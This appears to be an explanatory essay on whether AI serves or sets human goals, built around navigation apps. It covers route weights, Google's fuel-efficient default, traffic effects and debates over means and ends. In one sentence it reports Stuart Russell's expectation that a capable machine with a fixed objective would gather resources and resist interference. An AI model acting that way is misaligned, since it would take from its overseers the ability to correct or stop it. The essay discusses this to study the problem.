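# AI that serves human goals and AI that sets them

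## What it means to set a goal and to serve one

When a driver types an address into a navigation app, she chooses the destination and the app works out the route. The app is artificial intelligence (AI) that serves a human goal. By contrast, AI sets a goal when it decides for itself what result to pursue, or when it suggests a destination before the driver has thought of one. How much people can safely delegate to AI, and what control they keep when they do, depends partly on this distinction, which is less clear than the example suggests.

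The driver has chosen only the destination. She has left open which roads to take and how many minutes of her time a toll is worth. She can still refuse the directions by ignoring a turn, picking another route on the screen, changing the address, or putting the phone away and driving home from memory.

### Goals, objectives and the weight nobody stated

Arriving at the address is the *final goal*, the result the task is meant to achieve. It is final only relative to this task, since she is presumably going there for a further purpose, such as a dentist's appointment. Getting onto the motorway is a *subgoal*, an intermediate result worth pursuing only because it helps reach the final goal. If an accident closes the motorway, the app can drop that subgoal without her losing anything she wanted for its own sake.

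The *objective* is the full standard for ranking outcomes. It includes the final goal, the limits on reaching it (no ferries, arrive before nine) and the trade-off weights. A *trade-off weight* sets how much of one thing counts as worth a given amount of another.

Suppose one route takes 30 minutes and costs $6 in tolls, and another takes 42 minutes and is free. If each minute of driving counts as a cost of *w* dollars, the toll route costs 6 + 30*w* in total and the free route costs 42*w*. The toll route costs less exactly when 12*w* is more than 6, or when a minute is worth more than 50 cents. Both routes lead to the address, so the choice between them depends on *w*. If the driver did not supply a value, the company that made the app did, usually through a *default*, a setting that the software uses unless she changes it. Even "always show the fastest route" amounts to a value of *w* so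 large that no toll matters. An "avoid tolls" switch lets her set *w* close to zero, but not to anything between the two extremes.

So the driver set the final goal, but only part of the objective. It is unclear whether she *delegated* the rest. Delegation means handing a decision or an action to someone or something else while keeping the right to take it back. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, says that people should explicitly define and intend any such transfer, and that it should not generally happen secretly. The choice of roads meets this standard, because she asked the app for a route. It is more doubtful that the exchange rate between minutes and dollars does, because she may never have noticed that there was a decision to hand over.

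The driver can reject the route on the screen, but that does not correct the weight behind it, and she has little reason to reject it if she does not know that a slower free road exists. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people interact with language models, makes the general point that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI system's output does not by itself establish control over the action that output implements.

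### Personal autonomy

The driver's *personal autonomy* is at stake here, meaning her ability to form ends that are her own and to act on them. Autonomy is not quite the same as freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) ties freedom to the ability to act without constraint and, on some views, with enough resources to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. A landslide across the road makes the driver less free, but her wish to reach the address is still her own. If the roads are clear but someone has manipulated her into wanting to go, she is free to make the trip but lacks autonomy with regard to it.

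Philosophers usually divide the conditions for autonomy into two groups, competence and authenticity. *Competence* is the ability to choose and act well. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) lists the capacities behind it as memory, imagination, planning, self-control and emotional regulation. *Authenticity* means that a person's ends are her own, not distorted or illegitimately influenced from outside. For the driver, competence includes being able to judge a route, notice when the app is sending her wrong and get there anyway. Authenticity depends on why she wants to go. A person can lose either and keep the other. She may still choose her own destinations after she can no longer read a map, or navigate skillfully to places she wants to visit only because of an advertiser's influence.

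Losing competence at a task can be an acceptable trade. Buijsman and colleagues assess autonomy domain by domain, and they give the example of a programmer who comes to rely on a coding assistant and loses some of the ability to write code alone. If the programmer and assistant together produce better code than the programmer once did, Buijsman and colleagues see little to regret, because depending on a tool for one task often improves a person's autonomy in pursuing higher-level goals. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values. By that reasoning, a driver who has forgotten the back roads has lost something minor if a navigation app gets her to more of the places she wants to go.

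Authenticity is harder to define. On the most influential account, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed, a desire is a person's own if she also wants it to be the one that moves her to act. Critics answer that the same question then arises about this second desire. Manipulation can shape a person's reflective judgments about her desires as easily as the desires themselves, and if each endorsement needs a further endorsement, the regress has no end. Some defenders therefore add that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it. If they are right, asking the driver whether she really wants to go to the restaurant her phone suggested will not settle whether the wish is hers. One would also have to know how the wish arose, which is much harder to find out.

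### The division of labour since 1960

The idea that people should choose the goals and machines should help achieve them is nearly as old as AI research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals and criteria, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the "routinizable" work needed to prepare for a decision.

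His evidence was a record of how he spent his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He spent it searching, calculating, plotting, and instructing an assistant how to plot. Once, it took him several hours to put six sets of experimental results into comparable form and a few seconds to see what they meant. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate.

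One of his observations complicates the division of labour he drew from it. He wrote that his choices of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was feasible, and much less on his intellectual ability. If the same is true of other people, a machine that takes over the clerical work changes which goals they take up, even if it never proposes one. The navigation app plausibly has this effect on a driver who would once have declined an invitation to the far side of an unfamiliar city.

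Licklider did not think people would always set the goals. He wrote that they would do so "of course, at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines would one day dominate thinking. He guessed that people would have some 15 years to make use of the partnership before then, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also wanted computers to help formulate problems, the stage at which a person is still working out what to ask. Later writers who cite him for a clean split between human ends and mechanical means overstate how sharply he separated the two.

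Two months later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* how such a partnership goes wrong when the machine does precisely what its owner asked. He warned that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was speaking of machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the data to intervene before the action is complete. Writers often omit this condition when they repeat the warning.

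Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it at any time, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Being able to switch a machine off is useful only if the owner knows when to do it. Wiener compared the owner's situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

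By this standard the driver is fairly safe from a mistyped address, since she will soon notice that she is in the wrong part of town. But with a badly chosen *w*, she could spend a few extra dollars or minutes on every commute for years, and no single trip would look wrong.

Wiener also described draughts-playing programs that revised the weight they gave each feature of a position based on past games, and that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He took this as proof that machines can show originality. The programs' weights were estimates of what leads to a win, so anyone could check them by counting wins. A weight on tolls can't be checked this way, because every route that reaches the destination counts as a win. It reflects how much the driver cares about tolls, so only she can say whether it is right.

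Computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this arrangement its current name, the *standard model*. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes it as building machines whose actions can be expected to achieve their objectives: "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". He traces it to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends, and he finds the same pattern in control theory, statistics and economics. A navigation app is close to a textbook example, since it takes a goal and a cost function and looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

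Russell thinks the standard model cannot serve as a foundation for more capable systems. He argues that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a chessboard. The driver's unstated *w* is a small, harmless example. He expects that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would gather resources and resist interference. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the objective and learn it from human behaviour, and he models this as an *assistance game*. He still holds that the ends belong to people, who, unlike machines, are entitled to objectives of their own, but he drops the assumption that a person can write the objective down in full before the machine starts.

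### Deciding what to delegate

If nobody states an objective in full, some of it has to be delegated, and the practical question is who decides which parts. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent statements of AI ethics, containing 47 principles in total, and found that four of the statements explicitly include autonomy. Under the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, one of the six, people decide whether and how to delegate a decision to an AI system, and the delegation must serve "human-chosen objectives".

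Floridi and Cowls summarize the shared idea as a "decide-to-delegate" model. People should keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves. They may hand over a decision when some reason, such as efficacy, outweighs the loss of control, but they should be able to take it back. For example, a pilot can turn off the autopilot and regain full control. On this view, the driver gives up nothing important by letting software pick the roads, as long as she chose to do so and can change her mind.

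To meet this proviso, a person needs the information and competence to take a decision back, as well as the right to do so. Floridi and Cowls say that a decision about who should decide has to rest on knowledge of how the AI system would act in the person's place, and the driver who has never heard of *w* lacks that knowledge. They also ask only that delegation be overridable "in principle", but Wiener's factory owner could in principle have overridden his machines on any day of those six months. The pilot is a better case because pilots train to take over, though even this arrangement can fail. In the Boeing 737 Max incidents, as Buijsman and colleagues recount, the crews did not know what was failing or how to correct it.

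### Who sets the goal and who carries out the action

Discussions of AI often confuse who sets the goal with who carries out the action. The word "autonomous" adds to this confusion. Totschnig (2020) points out in *Fully Autonomous AI* that engineers generally use it for a machine that operates without human guidance and assume that the machine's goal is fixed, whereas philosophers generally reserve it for the capacity to decide one's own goal. A robotaxi that drives itself to the address a passenger enters is autonomous in the engineers' sense but not in the philosophers'. The word "agent" causes similar confusion. Russell notes that in AI it doesn't imply acting on anyone's behalf, and that even a thermostat qualifies.

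Taken separately, the two questions give four cases.

| | A person carries out the action | Software carries out the action |
|---|---|---|
| A person sets the goal | Route display: the driver enters an address and drives there herself | Robotaxi: the passenger enters an address and the car drives |
| The goal originates with software | Destination suggestion: the phone proposes a restaurant and the driver goes | Self-directed agent: software picks a result to pursue and pursues it |

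Replacing the route display with a robotaxi changes who acts but has no direct bearing on whose destination it is. The change matters a great deal for safety because, unlike a map, a robotaxi can hit someone. It is also the subject of a long argument over *tool AI*, meaning AI that works out and displays options but leaves the action to a person. When software suggests the destination, the driver still drives for the whole trip, but the software has done the part of the work that Licklider reserved for people. Someone who worried only about machines taking action would not object to the suggestion.

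The cases are not sharply separated. A suggestion becomes the driver's goal only when she adopts it, so we can say at most that the system "originates" the goal. Even with the plain route display, where the goal is clearly hers, part of the objective came from the company that set the default.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper that reports no experiments, Ferreira (2026) classifies agents by whether someone can revoke their authority to act, regardless of where their goals came from. An agent is *delegated* if someone holds a mandate over it, an authorization to act on that person's behalf which the person can revoke, and *autonomous* if nobody does. A robotaxi that nobody could redirect once it had set off would count as autonomous, even though a passenger had typed in the address. An assistant that chose its own errands would count as delegated as long as its user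 could cancel the arrangement. Ferreira separates revoking a mandate from shutting a machine down because different parties may hold the two powers. For example, a passenger might be able to change the destination while only the operating company can take the car off the road.

His scheme is a sensible guide to who should be responsible for what an agent does. It helps less with the destination suggestion, where the worry is about the driver's goals and has little to do with the software's authority. She can switch suggestions off whenever she likes, but she still will not know which of the places she has come to like she would have chosen without them.

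## How a navigation app turns a destination into a route

Route-planning software represents a road map as a *graph*, a set of points connected by links. The points are junctions, and each link is a stretch of road that a car can drive in one direction, so a two-way street is represented by two links. Each link has a *weight* of zero or more, which in the simplest case is the number of minutes it takes to drive that stretch. Finding the route between two points with the lowest total weight is called the *shortest-path problem*, even when the weights are minutes or dollars instead of distances.

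### Searching the map

The standard solution is Dijkstra's algorithm, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1956. Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, describe it in a survey of the field. In outline:

1. Give the starting point a distance of zero and every other junction a distance of infinity, meaning that the search has found no way there yet.
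2. Among the junctions not yet settled, take the one with the smallest distance and settle it. Its distance is now final.
3. For each road out of that junction, add the road's cost to the junction's distance. If the total beats the distance on record for the junction at the far end, replace the record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the destination is the junction being settled, then trace the route backwards.

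Suppose the driver's home connects to junction P, 4 minutes away, and junction Q, 9 minutes away. Driving from P takes 3 minutes to Q and 12 to the dentist, and driving from Q to the dentist takes 6. The search settles P first, at 4 minutes. Through P, the driver can reach Q in 7 minutes instead of 9, and the dentist in 16. The search then settles Q at 7 minutes, and finds that going through Q reduces the time to the dentist from 16 minutes to 13. The best route therefore runs from home to P to Q to the dentist. The search could safely settle P first because no road has a negative travel time. Any other way to P would have to begin with the 9-minute road to Q, so it would take at least 9 minutes.

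P and Q are subgoals, which the driver never chose and may not even know about.

On a large map the basic method does a lot of unnecessary work because it settles every junction closer than the destination, including those in the opposite direction. The A* algorithm adds a lower bound on the distance still to go, so the search tends to settle junctions towards the destination first. Running one search forwards from the start and another backwards from the destination roughly halves the number of junctions visited on a road network. The largest gains come from doing work in advance. Bast and colleagues report that, after hours of preparation, software can produce driving directions across a continent in milliseconds or less. Customizable Route Planning does part of this preparation using only the road layout, so a company can change the weights used to compare routes, such as travel times,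 without starting again.

The leading methods in the survey are also proven to find the route with the lowest total weight. Apart from ties, the weights assigned to the roads determine that route, and the search adds no other preferences. So if an app that uses one of these methods sends the driver down an odd road, the cause is the map or the weights.

### Traffic and alternatives

A fixed travel time for each stretch of road would be wrong for part of the day because traffic speeds change. In *Google Maps 101*, Lau (2020) gives the example of a California freeway where cars typically go 65 miles an hour in the early morning and 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Driving ten miles of it would take about 9 minutes in the early morning and 30 to 40 in the late afternoon.

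Google gets current traffic speeds from the phones of people driving with the app. But a driver with an hour's journey ahead needs to know how traffic will be moving on the last stretch when she reaches it, so Google combines live speeds with records of past traffic and uses machine learning to predict conditions further along the route. According to Google's documentation for developers, short routes depend largely on live data, while the distant parts of long routes rely more on historical patterns. Google also has to decide how much weight to give older records. When the pandemic changed traffic in 2020, Lau writes, Google reset its models to favour the previous two to four weeks over anything older.

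The app also has to find alternative routes. The second-best route on a graph is usually the best one with a detour around a single block, which is not a useful alternative. One remedy is to add a penalty to every road on the best route and search again, which steers the second search toward different roads. Someone has to decide how different an alternative must be, how much slower it may be, and how many to show. The app then ranks the routes that meet these limits from best to worst.

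### One destination, three routes

Suppose the search has found three routes to the dentist. Route A takes 30 minutes and costs $8.00 in tolls and fuel. Route B takes 34 minutes and costs $3.60. Route C takes 40 minutes and costs $3.00. To rank them, the app again needs *w*, the dollar value of a minute:

cost = *w* × minutes + dollars

Route A is 4 minutes faster than B and costs $4.40 more, so it is better than B if a minute is worth more than $1.10. Route B is 6 minutes faster than C and costs 60 cents more, so it is better than C if a minute is worth more than 10 cents. B is the best of the three if a minute is worth between 10 cents and $1.10, and C is best below 10 cents.

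| Value of a minute | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $9.50 | $5.30 | $5.00 | C |
| $0.50 | $23.00 | $20.60 | $23.00 | B |
| $1.50 | $53.00 | $54.60 | $63.00 | A |

The destination, roads, traffic and algorithm are the same in every row. Only the weight changes, so any difference in the route comes from the weight.

Route B is best for anyone who values their time at between $6 and $66 an hour, which must include many drivers. But an app that always picks the fastest route would choose A, and one that always picks the cheapest would choose C. A driver who values a minute at 50 cents and always takes the fastest route is $2.40 worse off per trip, by her own valuation, than if she took B, or $1,200 a year over 500 commuting trips.

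### Who sets the inputs

The weight is one input among many, and the driver supplies few of them. The division for an app like Google Maps is roughly this:

| Who | What they set |
|---|---|
| The driver | The destination, switches such as "avoid tolls", and the type of engine in her car if she enters it |
| The company | The defaults, which roads are eligible and how much their surface, size and directness count, how far to trust past traffic, and which alternatives appear |
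| Other drivers | Current speeds, through their phones, and reports of crashes, closures and roadworks |
| Local governments | Speed limits, tolls and legal restrictions |

Some inputs depend on both users and the company. According to Google's help page, the app assumes a petrol engine if the driver does not enter her engine type, because petrol is the most common type in most countries. Other drivers report obstructions, and the company decides how much to trust their reports.

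The company's part is the hardest to inspect. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) tabulates the criteria that several services publish for choosing a route. TomTom's "fastest" setting, for example, looks for the shortest travel time "while keeping the routes sensible". The table lists Google Maps' criteria as "not available". When the researchers requested the same trips from different services, the routes overlapped by 76 per cent on average, and for one trip in Milan by only 13 per cent. They attribute this to differences in objectives, search shortcuts and traffic records. Two drivers making the same trip can therefore get different directions because they use different apps, though the overlap figures don't show how much of the difference comes from priorities and how much from data.

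### Google's fuel-efficient default

In 2021 Google announced that Maps would no longer always recommend the fastest route. According to NREL, the US government laboratory that helped develop the feature, the app would default to the route with the lowest carbon footprint if it took about as long as the fastest one. If the greener route took longer, the app would show the difference and let the driver choose. In a wire report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, a Google director said that about half of routes had a greener option that added little or no time.

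The feature reached US drivers that October. Google's *3 new ways to navigate more sustainably with Maps* forecast that it could prevent over a million tons of carbon emissions a year, and told drivers who always wanted the fastest route to change their settings. Google extended the feature to Canada and nearly 40 European countries in 2022, according to its *2023 Environmental Report*.

The rule is much the same today. The app recommends the most fuel-efficient route when it has "roughly the same arrival time" as the fastest, according to Google's help page. If the fuel saving is too small or the extra driving time is significant, the app only displays the comparison. Switching off "Prefer fuel-efficient routes" restores the fastest route as the recommendation. Availability still varies by country. Engadget's *What the leaf icon on Google Maps really means* reports that the preference is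 on by default, and that drivers can enter their car's engine type but no other details, such as its weight or engine size.

This rule uses two thresholds rather than a single weight on minutes. One sets how much fuel a route must save and the other sets how much time it may add, but Google's help page gives no number for either. Suppose route B takes 4 minutes longer than route A and saves enough fuel to qualify. The app will recommend B if 4 minutes counts as "roughly the same", and A if the limit is 3 minutes. Tom's Guide's *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now* objects that the default treats time as less important whenever a route saves fuel, which suits commuters and delivery drivers badly. The headline goes too far, because a much slower route does not qualify. But the complaint that Google made this assumption for drivers is fair, because a driver who never opens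 the settings has had her objective changed, partly for other people's benefit.

Google's estimates of the savings have grown. ESG News' *Google Maps Expands Sustainable Travel Features Across Europe* puts the 2024 reduction at more than 2.7 million metric tons of greenhouse gases, with 500 million trips a month using the feature. Google's *AI for sustainability* puts the 2025 reduction at over 3 million tons, equivalent to taking roughly 700,000 petrol cars off the road for a year. In June 2026, Google still counted the feature among nine products that it credits with cutting other people's emissions (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*).

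These savings are modelled, and Google states that nobody has independently verified them. For each trip on a recommended efficient route, the company subtracts the fuel used from the fuel its model predicts for the fastest route, then adjusts for factors such as the mix of vehicles. The calculation assumes that the driver would otherwise have taken the fastest route, so the total includes savings from people who already took the efficient route before the app recommended it.

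The saving per person is also small and uncertain. Google estimates that 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025 and saved 2.1 million litres of fuel between them, or about 47 millilitres (three tablespoons) each. That month's saving was about 90 grams of greenhouse gas per person, whereas the 2024 figures imply around 450 grams for each trip. The two sets of figures may define a trip or a user differently, and Brazilian fuel contains a lot of ethanol, but the gap is wide enough to be a reason to treat the totals as rough.

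### When everyone gets the best route

On real roads, a driver's travel time also depends on how many others follow the same advice, which this section has ignored so far. Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a suburb for the city each morning. A bypass takes 30 minutes however many cars use it. A shorter road through a village takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars.

If only 600 of the 1,000 drivers know the village road, their trip takes 22 minutes, the other 400 take 30 minutes on the bypass, and the average is 25.2 minutes. Now everyone installs an app that recommends the fastest route. Drivers keep switching to the village road as long as it takes less than 30 minutes, until all 1,000 are on it and the trip takes 10 + 1,000/50 = 30 minutes. The 600 who already knew the road now take 8 minutes longer, and the other 400 save no time.

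The best split would put 500 cars on each road. The village road would then take 20 minutes and the bypass 30, for an average of 25. Compared with everyone taking the village road, half the drivers would arrive 10 minutes sooner and the rest no later. The split wouldn't last, because any driver on the bypass could save nearly 10 minutes by switching to the village road. She would slow each of the 500 cars already there by just over a second, a total of 10 minutes, but her own travel time wouldn't include that delay.

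Economists and traffic engineers call this *selfish routing*, and they call the ratio of total travel time to the best possible total the *price of anarchy*. Here it is 30/25, or 1.2. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) notes that researchers have commonly modelled navigation apps this way, and that some of these models link wide use of the apps to a less efficient network. Timing can also make traffic worse. In the model in Bianchin and Pasqualetti's *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (2020), drivers who all react to the same congestion keep switching between the two highways, and the jam moves with them.

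The example counts only drivers' minutes, not the effects on villagers. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists what diverted traffic can bring to a residential street, including noise, pollution, danger outside schools, and road repairs that local authorities and residents have to pay for. It cites press reports of such cases, including a 2017 New York Times article. Measuring how much of this traffic the apps cause is harder, because a counter on a side street records cars but not why drivers turned off.

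Researchers have mostly used simulation instead. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) models a freeway and the main roads alongside it. In the model, most traffic stays on the freeway when nobody has a navigation app. As more drivers use one, traffic moves onto the main roads. Travel times become equal when about 17 per cent of drivers use an app. The main roads have traffic lights and stop signs, and their designers never planned for that much traffic.

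Cornacchia and colleagues came closer to a measurement by using routes recommended by real services. They took trips from GPS records in Florence, Milan and Rome, requested directions from services including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and simulated morning peak traffic. They raised the share of drivers who followed the directions from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points. The remaining drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate imperfect knowledge.

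When all drivers followed a navigation app in heavy traffic, they used 12 to 14 per cent fewer roads in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent fewer in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent fewer in Rome. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut carbon dioxide emissions per vehicle by 19 to 22 per cent when everyone followed them. But in Rome, Google Maps cut emissions most when 40 per cent of drivers used it, and at high adoption emissions were up to 2.2 per cent higher than without any app. With Bing Maps, they were up to 9.1 per cent higher.

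Cars in these simulations moved towards highways and major arterial roads, not back streets. In Florence, the share of emissions on those major roads doubled from 18 to 36 per cent. This seems to contradict the stories of ruined neighbourhoods, but those stories usually arise when apps steer drivers around a crash or a closed lane, which the experiment did not test. The researchers requested directions for future dates, so the services worked from typical traffic, and the results don't rule out a live detour sending a queue of cars past a school.

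TomTom's eco-routing service followed the same pattern as the others, which affects how to read the savings Google calculates. Google compares each trip with the fastest route and adds up the differences. If thousands of drivers crowd onto the same efficient road, it may no longer be efficient, and the total will overstate what the city saved. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a simulation of Salt Lake City by Google's own researchers, estimated that the app saved its users 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their emissions. But the simulation used the light traffic of the pandemic, and Cornacchia and colleagues found that apps mostly help when traffic is light.

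On a crowded morning, the app serves each driver's objective separately, including the parts the company filled in. It does not serve the drivers as a group, who would do better with the even split, and the villagers' interests are not part of its calculation. To hold the split, the app would have to send 500 people down a road that its data showed was slower for them. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that the services do not attempt this because they can neither enforce nor predict what drivers will do. A driver on the bypass, for example, could always switch to a rival's app.

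The village has one way to influence drivers' routes, because governments set the tolls. If every driver values a minute at 50 cents, a $5 toll on the village road is equivalent to 10 extra minutes. With 500 cars on each road, both routes then cost $15 and nobody has a reason to switch. But if drivers follow an app that ranks routes by time alone, the toll only raises money. The company's choice of *w* therefore affects people other than the driver whose preference it is supposed to represent, and some ethical objections to automated routing are based on this effect.

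### What the driver now sees

In March 2026 Google released what it called the biggest update to driving in Maps in over a decade, starting in the United States. Daniel (2026), in *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*, wrote that the app would now describe the trade-offs between alternative routes, "like a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll". Maps had shown differences in fuel and arrival time since 2021, so only the wider range of comparisons is new. The same release added Ask Maps, which suggests places to go.

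Showing a driver routes A and B side by side, with the time and money each takes, is a good answer to part of the problem. Few people could say what a minute of driving is worth to them, but most can say whether they would pay $4.40 to arrive 4 minutes earlier. The driver can weigh time against money without putting a number on her preference. She can also allow for things the app has no data on, such as how nervous she is about being late today.

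The announcement includes less about how the app made the list. It leaves out the weighting that put one route at the top, how many minutes count as "roughly the same", and how much the app marks down a road for being narrow. It also has no mention of showing her how her choice would burden the people already on the road or those who live beside it.

She also cannot compare a route that the app doesn't show. Suppose it displays A and C but leaves out B, perhaps because B shares too many roads with A. If she values a minute at 50 cents, A and C each cost her $23.00. Either choice costs her $2.40 more than B would, even if the app describes the trade-off between A and C accurately and she chooses carefully.

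## Whether the choice of means can be separated from the choice of ends

A common defence of navigation apps is that they do not interfere with a person's ends. The driver decides where to go, and the app only finds her a better way to get there. If that is right, she can let the app choose every road without losing her say over anything she cares about for its own sake.

### Sunstein's GPS

In *The Storrs Lectures*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) uses the GPS device as his model of help that respects people's ends. He calls a government paternalistic when it doubts that people's choices will promote their own welfare and tries to influence those choices for their own good. *Means paternalism* accepts what people want and steers them towards a better way of getting it, while *ends paternalism* steers them towards something else. Helping car buyers who want to save money to take account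 of fuel costs is means paternalism. A government engages in ends paternalism if it steers people towards a long life when they would knowingly run certain risks for reasons they think good.

The GPS guides people's choice of means. They can ignore it and try their own route, but they know they risk defeating their own purpose. In a more recent post, *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein writes that he and the economist Richard Thaler would like to see equivalents of the GPS in many areas of life. Both favour *nudges*, which steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise, and they think a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

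Applied to the driver, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. She has chosen her destination.
2. She cares about the route only as a way of getting there.
3. The app knows better than she does which route will do that best.
4. She is free to ignore the app.
5. So when she follows it, she gets help with her own end and gives up no say over what her ends are.

The first premise is true of anyone who types in an address, and the third is usually true where traffic is concerned. The argument depends on the second, and Sunstein himself gives a reason to doubt it. As a test case for compulsory paternalism about means, he imagines a coercive GPS that forces cars to take the best route. He calls it "not an entirely attractive idea", since people may enjoy certain scenery or feel nostalgic about a longer road. But if a driver takes the coast road for the view, the view is part of what she wants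 from the trip. This is easy to miss with an ordinary GPS, because she can turn off for the coast whenever she likes.

A defender of the argument can reply that the scenery should have been counted as part of the driver's end. If she wants to reach the address by a pretty road within an hour, then an app that sends her down the motorway is working towards the wrong end, and the distinction between means and ends still holds. This reply is correct but incomplete, because few drivers set out with a complete objective, and some of what the company fills in will be ends.

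Sunstein concedes that the line between means and ends is not always sharp, and that it depends on how generally one describes a person's ends. If her end is for her life to go well, every intervention concerns means, however bossy it is, but if her end is to smoke this cigarette right now, nearly every intervention concerns ends. The address the driver typed is consistent with both "getting to the dentist", which makes the coast road a means, and "driving to the dentist along the coast", which makes the road part of the end.

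The hardest cases for him are those where a person wants something today and regrets it later. In these cases, he suggests setting aside the question of means and ends and asking what would promote her welfare over time, taking all relevant values into account. This may work for a regulator deciding what to do about smoking, but it gives less guidance to a company that makes a navigation app, because the company has no information about most of the values involved.

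Sunstein also discusses selective information. If a government knew all of a car buyer's concerns and gave her accurate information about each, it would be helping only with means. A label that grades cars on fuel economy, but not speed or style, draws attention to one concern and so affects ends a little. He warns against overstating this effect, since buyers cared about money before they saw the label. Similarly, an app that lists minutes, tolls and fuel encourages the driver to compare routes on those terms. This does little harm if time and money were already her main concerns, but it matters more if she was hoping for a quiet drive.

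### Deliberating about ends

Russell traces the standard model of AI to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aristotle's examples include a doctor, who does not deliberate about whether to heal, and an orator, who does not deliberate about whether to persuade. Each takes the end as settled and looks for a way to achieve it. But the Greek phrase that translators often translate as "means" is broader than the English word. It covers something like "the things that are towards the end", and philosophers disagree about how much that includes.

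Aurel Kolnai took the opposite position in his early 1960s paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*. He argued that working out how to bring about a fixed result is a technical problem, and that when people deliberate in earnest, they are usually deciding which of their aims to favour when they cannot achieve them all.

David Wiggins's 1970s paper *Deliberation and Practical Reason* defended Aristotle by reading the phrase broadly. Some things promote an end by causing it, as a taxi ride gets someone to the theatre. Others do so by being part of it, as the play is part of an evening at the theatre. Wiggins observed that people often start with only a vague description of what they want, and that the difficulty is working out what would count as having it.

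Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). To *specify* an end, in his sense, is to add details such as where, when, with whom or by what means, so that whatever satisfies the narrower description also satisfies the original one. People can do this well or badly, depending partly on how well the result fits the other things they care about. So they can reason about their ends, and they do some of that reasoning while they appear to be choosing means.

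Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to arrange "a pleasant evening out". The assistant could book a restaurant, a concert or a boat trip, and it also has to book a taxi. The taxi is only a means, because she would lose nothing by getting into town another way. The concert, however, would be the evening out itself, so the assistant decides what her pleasant evening will consist of when it picks the concert over the restaurant. This can look like a choice of means because all three bookings satisfy the request, but the request did not fully specify the end.

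She might also have learned something by choosing for herself. Comparing the concert with dinner, she notices that she has been picturing an old friend across the table. She wants to talk to him, which a concert would prevent, and if he is busy on Friday she would rather wait until Saturday. Her goal has changed from finding something to do on Friday to talking to him. If an assistant books the concert at once, it does what she asked, but she never thinks of her friend.

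One objection is that this proves too much. Every action has details, and if settling a detail always meant settling an end, nothing would be a mere means. But settling a detail doesn't always settle an end. If she would accept any other ride that cost the same and got her to the door at the same time, and would not feel that she had got something different, then the taxi was only a means for her. For someone who loves walking through town at dusk, the journey is part of what they want from the evening. The line between means and ends falls in different places for different people, so a software company cannot find it just by sorting decisions into types, such as treating destinations as ends and transport as means.

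People may also want to leave an end open. Sunstein distinguishes first-order agency, which is making choices, from second-order agency, which is choosing whether to make them. If someone would rather not choose, he thinks respecting her preference is the opposite of paternalism. A woman who says "surprise me" has deliberately left part of the end to someone else, and an assistant that responded with a long list of questions would serve her badly. If she says only "a pleasant evening out", it is hard to tell whether she wants a surprise or hasn't yet thought about it.

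### Reasons for preferring a road

Fossa (2024) argues in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* that the objection applies to navigation too, even though an address is a much more specific goal than a pleasant evening. He is mainly concerned with automated vehicles, which both plan and drive the route, but much of his argument also applies to a phone app.

Fossa accepts much of the case for automated route planning. It frees people's attention for things that matter more to them, and it lets them reach unfamiliar places, such as a hospital, without worrying about a wrong turn. It also uses more information about congestion than any driver has. If a driver wants to arrive as quickly and smoothly as possible, which Fossa thinks is generally a reasonable assumption, the software can carry out her intention better than she could.

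Navigation software picks the route that scores best on parameters its programmers selected, but those parameters leave out some of the reasons people have for preferring one road to another. A driver may want to avoid roads where someone will collect data about her without her consent, routes chosen to take her past particular shops as a form of advertising, or neighbourhoods she considers unsafe. In each case, the fastest route could get her to the right address on time and still go against something she cares about.

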